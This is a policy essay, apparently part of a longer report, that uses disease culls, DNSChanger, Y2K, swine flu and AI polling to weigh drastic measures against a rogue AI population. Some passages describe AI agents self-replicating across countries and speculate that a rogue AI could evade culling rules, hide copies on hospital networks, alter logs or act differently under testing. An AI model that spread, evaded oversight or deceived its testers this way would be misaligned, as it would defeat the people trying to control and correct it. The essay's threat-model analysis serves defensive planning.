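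People also doubted that canker was worth the trouble, since it doesn't harm humans. One University of Florida scientist told Florida Trend that without quarantine laws the disease "wouldn't greatly affect the marketability of the fruit". But those laws were in force, and growers who lost access to other markets lost money.

Six months after the court's decision, the first of three hurricanes crossed Florida. The storms blew the bacteria far beyond the known outbreaks. Canker affected 80,000 acres of commercial groves after the 2004 season. Although crews were removing 120,000 trees a week, 32,000 of those acres remained when Hurricane Wilma arrived in October 2005. Officials then estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would require them to destroy another 168,000 to 220,000 acres, roughly a quarter of the state's groves. By that point eradication threatened the industry it was supposed to protect,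 and the US Department of Agriculture abandoned it on 11 January 2006.

Less than a year earlier, the University of Florida had announced in *New UF/IFAS study says benefits of state citrus canker eradication program outweigh* (2005) that the programme was worth its cost. But the economists had prepared their cost estimates in June 2004, before the storms. The National Research Council blames the failure on time lost in court, the storms, a shortage of staff and money at the start, and poor communication, especially in ethnic neighbourhoods.

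Crews cut down more than 865,000 residential trees in Florida's fight against citrus canker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeowners lose round against Florida in citrus canker fight* (2012). The state offered owners $100 for the first tree, partly as a Walmart gift card, and $55 for each additional tree. A state spokesman defended the $55 payment in The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a bitter fight over cutting down orange trees*, saying it was what the federal government paid "people who make a living from their trees".

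Juries valued the trees more highly, but owners waited years for the money. A Broward County jury awarded $11.5 million in 2008. In 2012 an appeals court told owners in Broward and Palm Beach counties that they had to ask the legislature for payment. Legislators approved more than $37 million for Broward and Lee counties in 2017, but Governor Rick Scott vetoed it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state's Supreme Court let the veto stand, although one justice wrote that "the time has come for the State to pay up". Scott approved more than $52 million for Broward and Palm Beach the following year, according to WUSF's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees* (2018). In Orange County, a court valued a healthy tree at $344, more than six times the $55 offer. Homeowners there eventually won $700 a tree, about half of it interest and fees, Mike Schneider reported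 in *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed*.

### The ostriches in British Columbia

In December 2024, ostriches began to die at Universal Ostrich Farms in Edgewood, a small community in British Columbia. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency found H5N1 bird flu in samples from two dead birds and ordered the destruction of the whole flock, with the farm's boundary as the limit of the cull. Sixty-nine birds had died by mid-January 2025, when the deaths stopped. More than 300 remained, and they looked healthy.

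The owners said the survivors had become immune and could be useful for antibody research. They asked the agency to test the birds, but it refused, arguing that a healthy-looking bird could still carry the virus and that countries that buy Canadian poultry expect Canada to destroy infected flocks. The Federal Court upheld the order in May 2025, and an appeal court did the same in August. The judges considered whether the agency had acted reasonably within its powers, so they did not determine whether any of the birds were still infected.

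Supporters camped at the farm for months, and senior American officials, including the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked Canada to spare the flock. Global News' *The B.C. ostrich cull controversy, explained* describes local tensions that led to vandalism and an alleged assault. On 6 November 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the farm's appeal, and marksmen began shooting the birds that evening.

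The long delay weakened the case for the cull whether or not the ostriches still carried the virus. If they did, wild birds and visitors had been exposed to it for ten months after the last reported death. If they didn't, the cull removed no infection, although it still showed trading partners that Canada would enforce its policy.

The dispute continued after the birds were killed. A year later, the owners sued the federal government for cruelty and inadequate compensation, and demanded payment for 37 birds they consider missing, according to *B.C. ostrich farm files lawsuit demanding compensation for 37 birds* (Cornish, 2026). They are also claiming for the loss of a planned dietary pill business. *Ostrich farm sues for loss of dietary pill business* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports their projection of $200 million in revenue, which no court has yet assessed.

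### Why owners resisted

Bird flu and the culls against it had already killed more than 14 million birds on Canadian farms since late 2021, mostly chickens and turkeys, with little public opposition, so the number of healthy animals killed doesn't explain the protests. Those birds would have gone to slaughter within months or a few years anyway, but ostriches can live for decades, and the owners in Edgewood had named many of theirs. There was a similar difference in Florida, where many growers supported the eradication programme because it protected their business, while homeowners lost a tree in their own garden to protect somebody else's exports.

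The owners could see that their animals or trees looked healthy, but they could not check the model or test used to justify destroying them. Officials made this worse when they refused to test again, as in Edgewood, British Columbia. A negative result might not have changed the decision there, but the refusal convinced many supporters that the agency was afraid of what a test would show.

Low payments added to the anger in Florida and in Canada, which paid at most C$3,000 per ostrich. But British farmers generally received at least the market value of their animals and many still fought the cull, so low payments can't fully explain the opposition. These three campaigns also became famous because people fought them. Most culls get little attention, so these cases don't show that culls usually meet strong resistance.

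Few people are as attached to a router as they are to a calf, but they may care strongly about what a machine holds, such as family photographs or years of work. A laptop with a hidden copy of a rogue AI could also seem to its owner to be working perfectly.

### DNSChanger

The authorities have faced a similar choice with computers. DNSChanger was malware that made a computer look up website addresses on servers run by criminals, who could then send users to false sites and earn money from advertisements. In November 2011 the FBI and its partners arrested the gang and seized the servers. At least 568,000 internet addresses were using those servers, and without a replacement their users would have been unable to load websites.

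The FBI therefore asked Paul Vixie of the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, to install clean servers on the night of the arrests. Baldor (2012), in *Hundreds of thousands may lose Internet in July*, put the cost of running them for eight months at about $87,000, or roughly 15 cents per affected address. A court had set a March 2012 deadline for shutting them down but extended it to 9 July because so many users were still infected. One internet provider had estimated that about 50,000 of its customers were infected, according to a court filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012).

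About 211,000 addresses were still using the servers the day before they closed, according to Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012). The number had fallen by 63% in eight months. Vixie explained on CircleID that progress was so slow because many victims had to reinstall Windows, the malware had also changed the settings of home routers, and people who saw security warnings all day ignored one more. A later Georgia Tech study, publicised by the industry group M3AAWG, found that phone calls, notices with bills and redirection to a special web page were among the most effective ways of reaching victims.

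The shutdown caused little disruption, partly because several large providers had set up substitute servers. AT&T planned to keep its affected customers online until the end of the year. Scientific American's *"Doomsday Virus" Fizzles Out, Thanks to Internet Providers* pointed out that this removed the customers' incentive to repair their machines. Vixie opposed making such servers permanent, but he could accept a provider using them to cut off infected customers in small batches, so that they would call for help. Verizon took a middle course and sent infected customers to a page that explained the problem and offered free technical support.

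Unlike Florida's healthy trees, these computers were infected, but their owners were just as innocent. The authorities could wait because they already controlled the servers that made the malware profitable. The infected machines remained vulnerable to other attacks, but the gang could no longer use them. A rogue AI copy running on the computer itself would keep working as long as the machine had power, and keeping the owner online could keep the copy online too. Verizon's method would suit that case better if the restricted connection reached only the repair page, though a copy might keep running offline or find another connection.

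### Where the disease analogy breaks down

A ring cull should do much less collateral damage with computers than with animals, because a technician can wipe a machine and restore it from a backup. This advantage is smaller if the backup also contains the intruder. If a company takes ten days to notice a break-in, the median that Air and colleagues cite, it may have to restore a backup from before the break-in and lose ten days of work. It could copy its recent files first, but then it would have to check that nothing else came with them. Many households have no backup, and a hospital may be unable to spare a machine for even an hour.

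A felled tree can't catch canker again, and Britain's cull helped partly by leaving the virus fewer animals to infect. Wiping computers would not reduce the number of targets in this way, because a restored computer with the same weakness can be hacked again the next day. Defenders would also have to repair the weakness, which would be closer to vaccination. If the maker of an off-brand television box has stopped issuing updates, the only reliable protection may be to disconnect the box for good.

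Distance is also a poor guide on a network. In Air and colleagues' demonstration, a model copied itself from Canada to Finland and India within hours, so a ring on a map would have been useless. Defenders would have to base the ring on connections between machines, such as shared passwords or regular file exchanges. Such a ring can grow much faster than a circle on the ground, whose area only quadruples when its radius doubles. If each machine has 20 such connections and they don't overlap, a ring of one step contains 20 other machines, two steps about 400 and three steps about 7,600.

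Culling within a fixed radius works less well when a disease can jump long distances. When Cunniffe and colleagues changed their model so that canker sometimes travelled very far, even at a moderate infection rate no radius could keep the chance of losing more than a fifth of the trees below 10%. A rogue AI with stolen passwords for distant servers would probably spread in a similar way. Culling the machines it is known to have contacted, as British officials did with farms linked to an infected one, looks more promising than using a fixed radius, provided that the machines' records can be trusted.

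The hardest difference to overcome is that a rogue AI could deliberately adapt to a rule about what gets destroyed, whereas canker bacteria could not respond to the 1,900-foot rule. Even a cull of animals can change the survivors' behaviour. In a British trial, culling badgers reduced tuberculosis in cattle inside the culled areas but increased it just outside, probably because the surviving badgers roamed more widely. If a rogue AI learned that defenders wiped everything within two steps of a detected copy, it could place its next copy three steps away. It could also leave traces of itself on a hospital's network, forcing defenders to choose between shutting down the hospital and breaking their rule.

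Defenders could make the rule harder to evade by keeping it secret or varying it unpredictably, but then owners whose machines were wiped couldn't check whether the rule had covered those machines. Florida's homeowners at least knew the radius and could measure the distance to the nearest diseased tree themselves.

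## Why visible disruption weighs more than harm that never happens

Florida's residents could see the backyard trees that crews had cut down, but nobody could tell how many groves this had saved from canker. Measures against rogue AI would have the same problem. A wrongly suspended customer can be identified and can complain about lost income, while a prevented attack leaves no victim and no proof that it was coming. When OpenAI stopped its test runs in July 2026, it knew what research it had delayed, but not which systems the agents would have broken into next.

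### Where the asymmetry comes from

One cause is that people can see what happened but not what would have happened without the measure, and they need to compare the two to judge its value. Even specialists tend to count only what they can see. Leder-Luis (2026), in *Prioritizing Prevention*, points out that assessments of anti-fraud work often count only the money recovered and leave out the fraud it deterred. By that standard, an office that costs $10 million, recovers $8 million and deters $30 million of fraud would look like a waste of money.

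Sympathy for identifiable victims may also give visible disruption more weight. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to a named girl in Mali as to a cause described with statistics. A larger replication published in 2023 found no such difference, so the effect on generosity may be weak. Even so, a named victim can sue or talk to a reporter, which nobody can do about an attack that didn't happen.

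People may also judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that could also kill some. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later found much weaker evidence of this bias when they asked the question differently. Some of the reluctance may also come from a moral principle, since many people think it is wrong to harm one person to protect another.

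Blame also matters, and it falls most easily on whoever gave the order. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, model a politician who wants to be re-elected and can pay to prevent a possible disaster. If she does nothing, voters learn whether the threat was real, because the disaster either strikes or doesn't. If she acts, they may never learn. For example, if a floodgate holds back all the water, voters can't tell whether the town would have flooded without it.

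Let *p* be the chance of disaster as she understands it, and *y* the chance that voters never find out whether her action was necessary. If she does nothing, she wins with probability 1 − *p*. If she acts, she wins if the threat was real, or if it wasn't but nobody finds out, which gives *p* + (1 − *p*)*y*. She therefore acts when

*p* > (1 − *y*) / (2 − *y*)

In this model, if voters always learn whether the disaster would have happened without action, a leader acts only when the chance of disaster exceeds 50%. If they learn this half the time, a 33% chance is enough, and if they never learn it, she acts on almost any threat. She is more willing to act when voters can't learn what would have happened, because nobody can prove that she overreacted.

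The result depends on voters giving her the benefit of the doubt, and on the action harming no one who would turn against her anyway. Suppose that harm to bystanders lowers her chance of re-election by 30 percentage points, whatever voters learn about the threat. If they learn the truth half the time, she now acts only when the chance of disaster exceeds 53%. Visible disruption can therefore deter a leader who would have acted if the only problem were that voters might not see the benefits.

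Collateral costs can also be hard to see. Italian businesses blocked by Piracy Shield lost customers without knowing they had been blocked, and a Spanish court found that LaLiga's challengers had not shown specific damage. The imbalance between disruption and averted harm should be greatest for account suspensions, because victims know immediately what they have lost, and smaller for secret blocklists.

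### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for the asymmetry in the results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across more than 3,000 counties. For each county, they separately added up federal spending on disaster relief (such as payments to farmers who had lost crops) and on preparedness (such as flood control) over the three years before each election. They then estimated how extra spending in a county changed the vote for the president's party, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous result, national swings and lasting differences between counties.

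Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, and the margin of error rules out an effect nearly as large as relief's. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in total. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

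The statistical margin of error alone puts the $15 estimate anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar would probably achieve less if the government had already paid for the best projects.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voting pattern. Voters did not respond more to spending in the final year before an election, so simple short-sightedness is unlikely. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though it should have been easier to credit the right president for those. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, had no detectable effect. This supports the idea that identifiable beneficiaries matter, although only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would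 reward it. Healy and Malhotra also suggested, but did not test, that voters may undervalue preparedness because they can't see what would have happened without it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. Its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised disaster spending through higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, while others had refused to. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

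Both findings can be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Every respondent in the survey knew what the governor had done, but few voters know how much Washington has spent on their county's flood defences. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about prevention. Politicians who make that mistake have little reason to publicise their preventive work.

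To check whether people meant their survey answers, Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of legislature-referred measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Politicians can also put a measure to voters when support is likely to be high. California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Such moments may pass quickly. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defences as a top rebuilding priority in late 2006, but only 2% of voters named them as the top concern by mid-2008.

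In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that voters are unlikely to punish officials for prevention spending if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. A hurried campaign against rogue AI might meet none of these conditions. A mass suspension can also take away one person's livelihood and leave the neighbours unaffected, whereas a levee costs each taxpayer a little. The disaster studies are therefore better evidence of whether voters would fund preparation for rogue AI than of whether they would forgive the harm from a drastic measure.

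### How rational voters can discourage prevention

Voters who ignore prevention may be acting rationally. According to *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023), rational voters may respond to a disaster they blame on no one, because it gives them new information about the politician in office. For example, voters can see how well a governor organises relief after a flood, but they learn little about a governor who builds a levee if no flood tests it.

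In the formal model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Fully rational voters are certain that politicians spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) explains why voters are suspicious of spending on prevention. It is hard to tell in advance whether a new seawall is necessary or is being built because the mayor's friend owns the construction company, whereas anyone can see after a flood that the ruined houses need rebuilding.

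A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 70% of politicians are honest and the rest would use a prevention budget to enrich their friends. Honest politicians propose a large programme 20% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time. The chance that a politician who proposes one is honest is then

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

An unknown challenger has a 70% chance of being honest, so voters have good reason to replace the politician even though her programme might be good. Honest politicians expect this and propose less prevention, which makes anyone who still proposes a large programme look even more suspicious. Voters end up with too little prevention, and none of them can improve the outcome by trusting a politician who proposes more.

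Andrews and colleagues studied this suspicion in an experiment. Four players could pay for a levee to save their money from an imaginary flood, but only a fifth player, the leader, knew what it cost. In one version, the leader kept a quarter of anything the players paid above the true cost, and so had a reason to exaggerate it. According to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, the researchers examined how trust erodes when people know leaders can profit from the policies they support. A company that called for shutting down a competitor's model would invite the same suspicion, even if the model were dangerous.

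In a second version of Fishman and Klunover's model, voters also use a leader's decision to judge whether she is competent, meaning better informed about the threat than they are. An uninformed leader always makes the same choice because she has no information that would change it. If informed leaders made that choice only some of the time, voters would see it as a sign of ignorance, and leaders who made it would lose votes. So the only stable outcomes are that every leader acts or that none does, whatever the informed ones know. A government with classified evidence of a rogue AI population could face similar pressure to ignore it.

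### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. When Britain introduced mass immunisation against diphtheria, doctors had to immunise roughly 600 children to save one life, and the other children would have survived without the vaccine.

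During the COVID-19 pandemic, people began to use "prevention paradox" for the idea that successful precautions make a danger look exaggerated, as the German virologist Christian Drosten did in 2020. That problem arises because people can't see the harm that was prevented, whereas Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many lives a measure had saved.

Both could affect a campaign against rogue AI. In the earlier example, a rogue population would do $200 million of damage, and a mass suspension would prevent 40% of it. The benefit averages 80 cents for each of 100 million users, while 100,000 wrongly suspended users lose $200 each. Proof that the suspension worked might stop people from calling it a false alarm, but the wrongly suspended users would still have a much stronger reason to campaign against it than anyone else would have to defend it.

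### Y2K and the 1976 swine flu vaccine

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing this "Y2K" fault. When 1 January 2000 passed without a major failure, many people decided the danger had never been real.

Before 2000, engineers set the clocks on test systems forward and saw some of them fail, so they had direct evidence of what uncorrected programs would do. The quiet new year therefore didn't prove that the Y2K repairs had been unnecessary. A few faults also remained. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

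A better argument for the sceptics was that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea reportedly spent much less and also had few problems. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected, and some depended less on computers. The threat was real, but the comparison still suggests that richer countries paid to check many systems that their owners could have repaired cheaply after a failure.

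In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu virus, and tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught it. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States. About 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, received the vaccine between October and December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine was linked to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 cases. The government stopped the programme, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, lost his job.

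In this case the public saw no benefit because there was none. The virus had not spread in the months before vaccination began, and it did not spread among the four fifths of Americans who were never vaccinated, so the programme could not have prevented an epidemic.

That doesn't settle whether Ford's decision was reasonable when he made it. If a pandemic had a 10% chance of happening, officials who prepared for it would look foolish nine times out of ten. But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. The officials could have stockpiled it and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone. Waiting might have led to more deaths if the virus had spread quickly, but it would have given the government a chance to notice that the virus wasn't spreading.

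People can also blame a drastic measure for harm it did not cause. In October 1976 three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after receiving the swine flu vaccine, and several states paused vaccination, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. When officials vaccinate millions of people, some will die shortly afterwards by coincidence. Similarly, some businesses would fail in the week after a mass suspension whether or not it had affected them.

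### How to make prevented harm visible

Testing captured copies of a rogue AI would be the nearest equivalent of setting a clock forward. Investigators could run one on an isolated network with realistic weaknesses and measure how quickly it spread. If the number of copies doubled every three days, 1,000 copies would become 128,000 in three weeks. If it doubled every ten days, they would become only about 4,300. The estimate of prevented harm would therefore differ about 30-fold depending on the result. The test could still mislead if the network were easier to attack than real ones, or if the copy recognised the test and behaved differently.

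Logs could show what the copies tried to do after defenders cut them off, such as passwords they tried or payments a bank refused. Most of these attempts might have failed even without the measure. If 2% of 5,000 blocked logins would have succeeded, the measure prevented 100 intrusions rather than 5,000. Network companies' records would be more reliable than records on hacked machines, where a copy could alter them. Investigators may also have less evidence than METR had after the Hugging Face incident, when it could read the agents' written reasoning.

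Comparisons with places that did not act could reveal the effect of a measure on the whole population. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the numbers of copies in a country before and after it acts, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the numbers in a similar country that does nothing over the same period, then

copies prevented = *A*₀ × (*B*₁ / *B*₀) − *A*₁

Suppose the number of rogue AI copies grows from 1,000 to 2,000 in a country that acts, and from 500 to 4,000 in one that doesn't. At the second country's growth rate, the first would have had about 8,000 copies, so the measure prevented about 6,000. Its citizens would have seen only that it suspended thousands of accounts and the number of copies still doubled.

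The estimate would be too high if copies moved to the country that did nothing. It would be too low if the measure protected that country too, or if the country that acted searched harder and so found more of its copies. Regions or companies that introduced the same measure at different times would provide more comparisons, especially if the order were random.

A platform could run a similar comparison on its own users. Instead of suspending every flagged account, it could leave a random 1% open under tight limits and watch them closely. Leaving any rogue account open carries a risk, so the limits would have to stop it from renting servers or sending files. If 80 out of 1,000 such accounts turned out to be rogue, about 8% of the suspended accounts probably were too. The platform would have good reason to restore the suspended accounts if almost none of the open ones turned out to be rogue.

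## How much disruption the public says it would accept, and does accept

Proof that a measure had worked would come only after people had put up with it, so a government deciding whether to act would want to know the tolerance ceiling in advance. The tolerance ceiling is the most disruption the public will accept from a measure at a given time. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2026, but hardly any about how much disruption they would accept.

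### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Of those surveyed, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30% said they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% said they should slow down.

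Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

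People can be worried about something without wanting to give up much to prevent it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That was before the Hugging Face incident, and AI has probably moved up the list since. Even in September, though, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents, the danger a campaign against rogue AI would address.

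### Where the 86% for a kill switch comes from

A different 86% figure has become better known in Congress. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that 86% of voters "support requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". Lieu repeated the figure in an August article, *AI is already too powerful* (2026), without naming the pollster.

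The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked whether they agreed or disagreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In rounded figures, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. The margin of error was 4.2 points. AIPI recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and weighting can only partly correct for the ways in which people who join such panels differ from everyone else.

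The statement mentions no law, no duty on developers and no official with the power to order a shutdown, although the bill would create all of these. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question "did not specify a mechanism". The question also named no costs or objections, whereas many others in the poll summarised what critics say. Support was lower in those questions, for example 59% for government safety testing and 55% for working with other countries on shared standards. Those questions were about different proposals, so the objections may not explain the gap. The off-switch question also follows a statement in the published questionnaire that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, which may have made some people more likely to agree.

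The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), has a stake in the subject. It says it educates policymakers and the public about AI, and its *New Polling* (2026) describes it under a joint heading with the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's backers. But AIPI published the poll's full wording, and a neutral pollster would probably have found a large majority for the same sentence, since it is hard to think of a reason to want a powerful machine that nobody can turn off.

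The timing of the interviews matters more, because nobody in the sample had yet seen a government take an AI model away from its users. AIPI finished its interviews on 11 June, and the Commerce Department's order took Fable and Mythos offline the next evening.

### Why support for a switch does not measure tolerance of its use

No published survey appears to measure how many days without AI services, or without the internet, people would accept to remove a rogue AI. Quinnipiac's question about standards that slow development comes closest, but slower development mostly costs companies money and delays future products, while people keep the services they already use.

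Suppose that a person considers only her own interests. She will put up with a shutdown for at most

*d* = *q* × *b* / *v*

days, where *q* is the probability she gives to the threat being real, *b* is what removing it would be worth to her and *v* is what she loses per day. Take two people who both think the threat is 50% likely and would both pay $40 to be rid of it. One uses a chatbot for recipes and loses $2 a day, so she tolerates ten days. The other runs a translation business on the same model, loses $100 a day and tolerates about five hours. Both would happily have told AIPI that there should be an off switch, because a switch costs them nothing until somebody uses it.

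In online experiments published in 2019, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans whether they would give up other digital services for a year in return for various sums. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines and $8,400 to go without email, or roughly $48 and $23 a day. Most of these choices were hypothetical, and none involved giving up a service to avert a threat. Still, the amounts give reason to doubt that people would regard a week offline as a small sacrifice.

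People may also overestimate how much they would miss a service. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Afterwards the group used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up again. But the study included only people who had agreed to deactivate for a modest payment, so it left out those who would have missed Facebook most. A similar survey about AI would need to include people who rely on it for their work as well as people who don't.

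### What a price or an alternative does to support

A POLITICO poll did specify costs, though on a related topic, building a data centre near people's homes. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,093 American adults online from 16 to 19 January 2026, with a margin of error of two points. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, report that support halved if the project would add $10 a month to energy bills. At $25, 39% of those who had been open to a project still supported it and 48% opposed it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%.

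Willingness to pay to combat climate change seems to fall most over the first few dollars. Plautz and Marshall cite a 2023 University of Chicago poll in which a majority would pay $1 a month, 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40. Quadrupling the price from $10 reduced support by only seven points. A fairly large minority apparently cares enough about the cause to pay, while the other supporters agreed only when it was almost free.

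Attitudes to local data centres are an indirect guide to public tolerance of drastic measures against rogue AI. A data centre mainly benefits its owner and users elsewhere, so a neighbour who refuses to pay for it isn't refusing to pay for safety. A higher bill also continues every month, while a shutdown might end within days. Opinion has also moved since January, when the POLITICO poll found 37% in favour of a data centre within three miles, 28% against and 36% neutral. By September, 72% told Quinnipiac that they would oppose one in their community, up from 65% in March, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). POLITICO's neutral option probably explains part of the difference between the two polls. An order to close a data centre could be popular in the town where it stands, since most of the customers who lost service would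 live somewhere else.

Support for a drastic option also depends on what else the pollster offers. AIPI put the same two bans to voters against a weak alternative and then against a stronger one:

| Drastic option | Alternative offered | Chose the drastic option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| The same ban | Required safety measures | 21% |
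| No data centres in the area | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| The same ban | Data centres with AI rules | 38% |

A headline figure can therefore mislead in either direction. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a large majority for pausing AI. Two to three weeks later, only 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop. A government could probably win a majority in a poll by presenting a shutdown as the only alternative to doing nothing, but it might lose that majority once a critic described a narrower measure.

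### Compliance with pandemic restrictions

Pandemic restrictions show how people respond when a drastic measure lasts for months. In March 2020 Britain's chief medical adviser, Chris Whitty, warned that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for evidence of this. When the lockdown came two weeks later, a YouGov poll found that 93% supported it, and large majorities still backed a third national lockdown the following January.

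Anna Petherick and colleagues tested for fatigue with surveys of about 239,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. Over those months, people reported a modest decline in keeping their distance from others but an increase in wearing masks. They seem to have tired of the more demanding habit while getting used to the easier one, a difference that a single measure of compliance would miss.

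People in these surveys described their own behaviour, and some probably exaggerated. Patricio Goldstein, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Luca Sartorio avoided that problem by comparing official restrictions with mobility data and deaths in 152 countries up to the end of 2020. Lockdowns reduced both movement and deaths, but the effect was significantly weaker after about four months of strict rules. Non-compliance was only part of the reason, because the same fall in movement also prevented fewer deaths than it had earlier.

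What people said and what they did differed most on self-isolation. Louise Smith and colleagues analysed repeated surveys of British adults from March to August 2020. About 70% said they would isolate if they developed symptoms of COVID-19, but only 18% of those who had recently had symptoms said they had not left home. A later analysis, with data up to January 2021, used a different measure and put full adherence at 43%. Many of those who went out had not recognised their symptoms as COVID-19. People in financial hardship were also less likely to isolate.

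People complied far more when a test had confirmed the infection. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 80% of people in England who had tested positive followed the isolation rules fully in early February 2022. The legal duty to isolate ended on 24 February, and in late March 53% still did so. The government had also ended support payments for people who isolated, and the Omicron variant was milder than earlier ones, so the law doesn't explain all of the earlier compliance.

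These studies apply most to measures that need everybody's cooperation, such as asking households to unplug an infected television box. A developer can disable a model without its users' cooperation, but users can still switch to a model they run themselves or complain until the developer gives in.

### The users who got GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for 15 months, from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Many users complained on Reddit and X that the new model was colder or had disrupted the way they worked, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

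ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and only a small fraction of them can have joined the protest. Huiqian Lai's study of 1,482 posts found that some users objected to losing a work tool and others to losing a companion, and that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. OpenAI could also give in easily, because it still had the model and restoring it put nobody at any obvious risk.

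OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model on 13 February. This time users had two weeks' notice and had been able to try the replacements for months. They again protested and signed petitions, but the company went ahead. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though with about 800 million weekly users, that could mean several hundred thousand people. The share was low partly because free users had been unable to choose the model since August.

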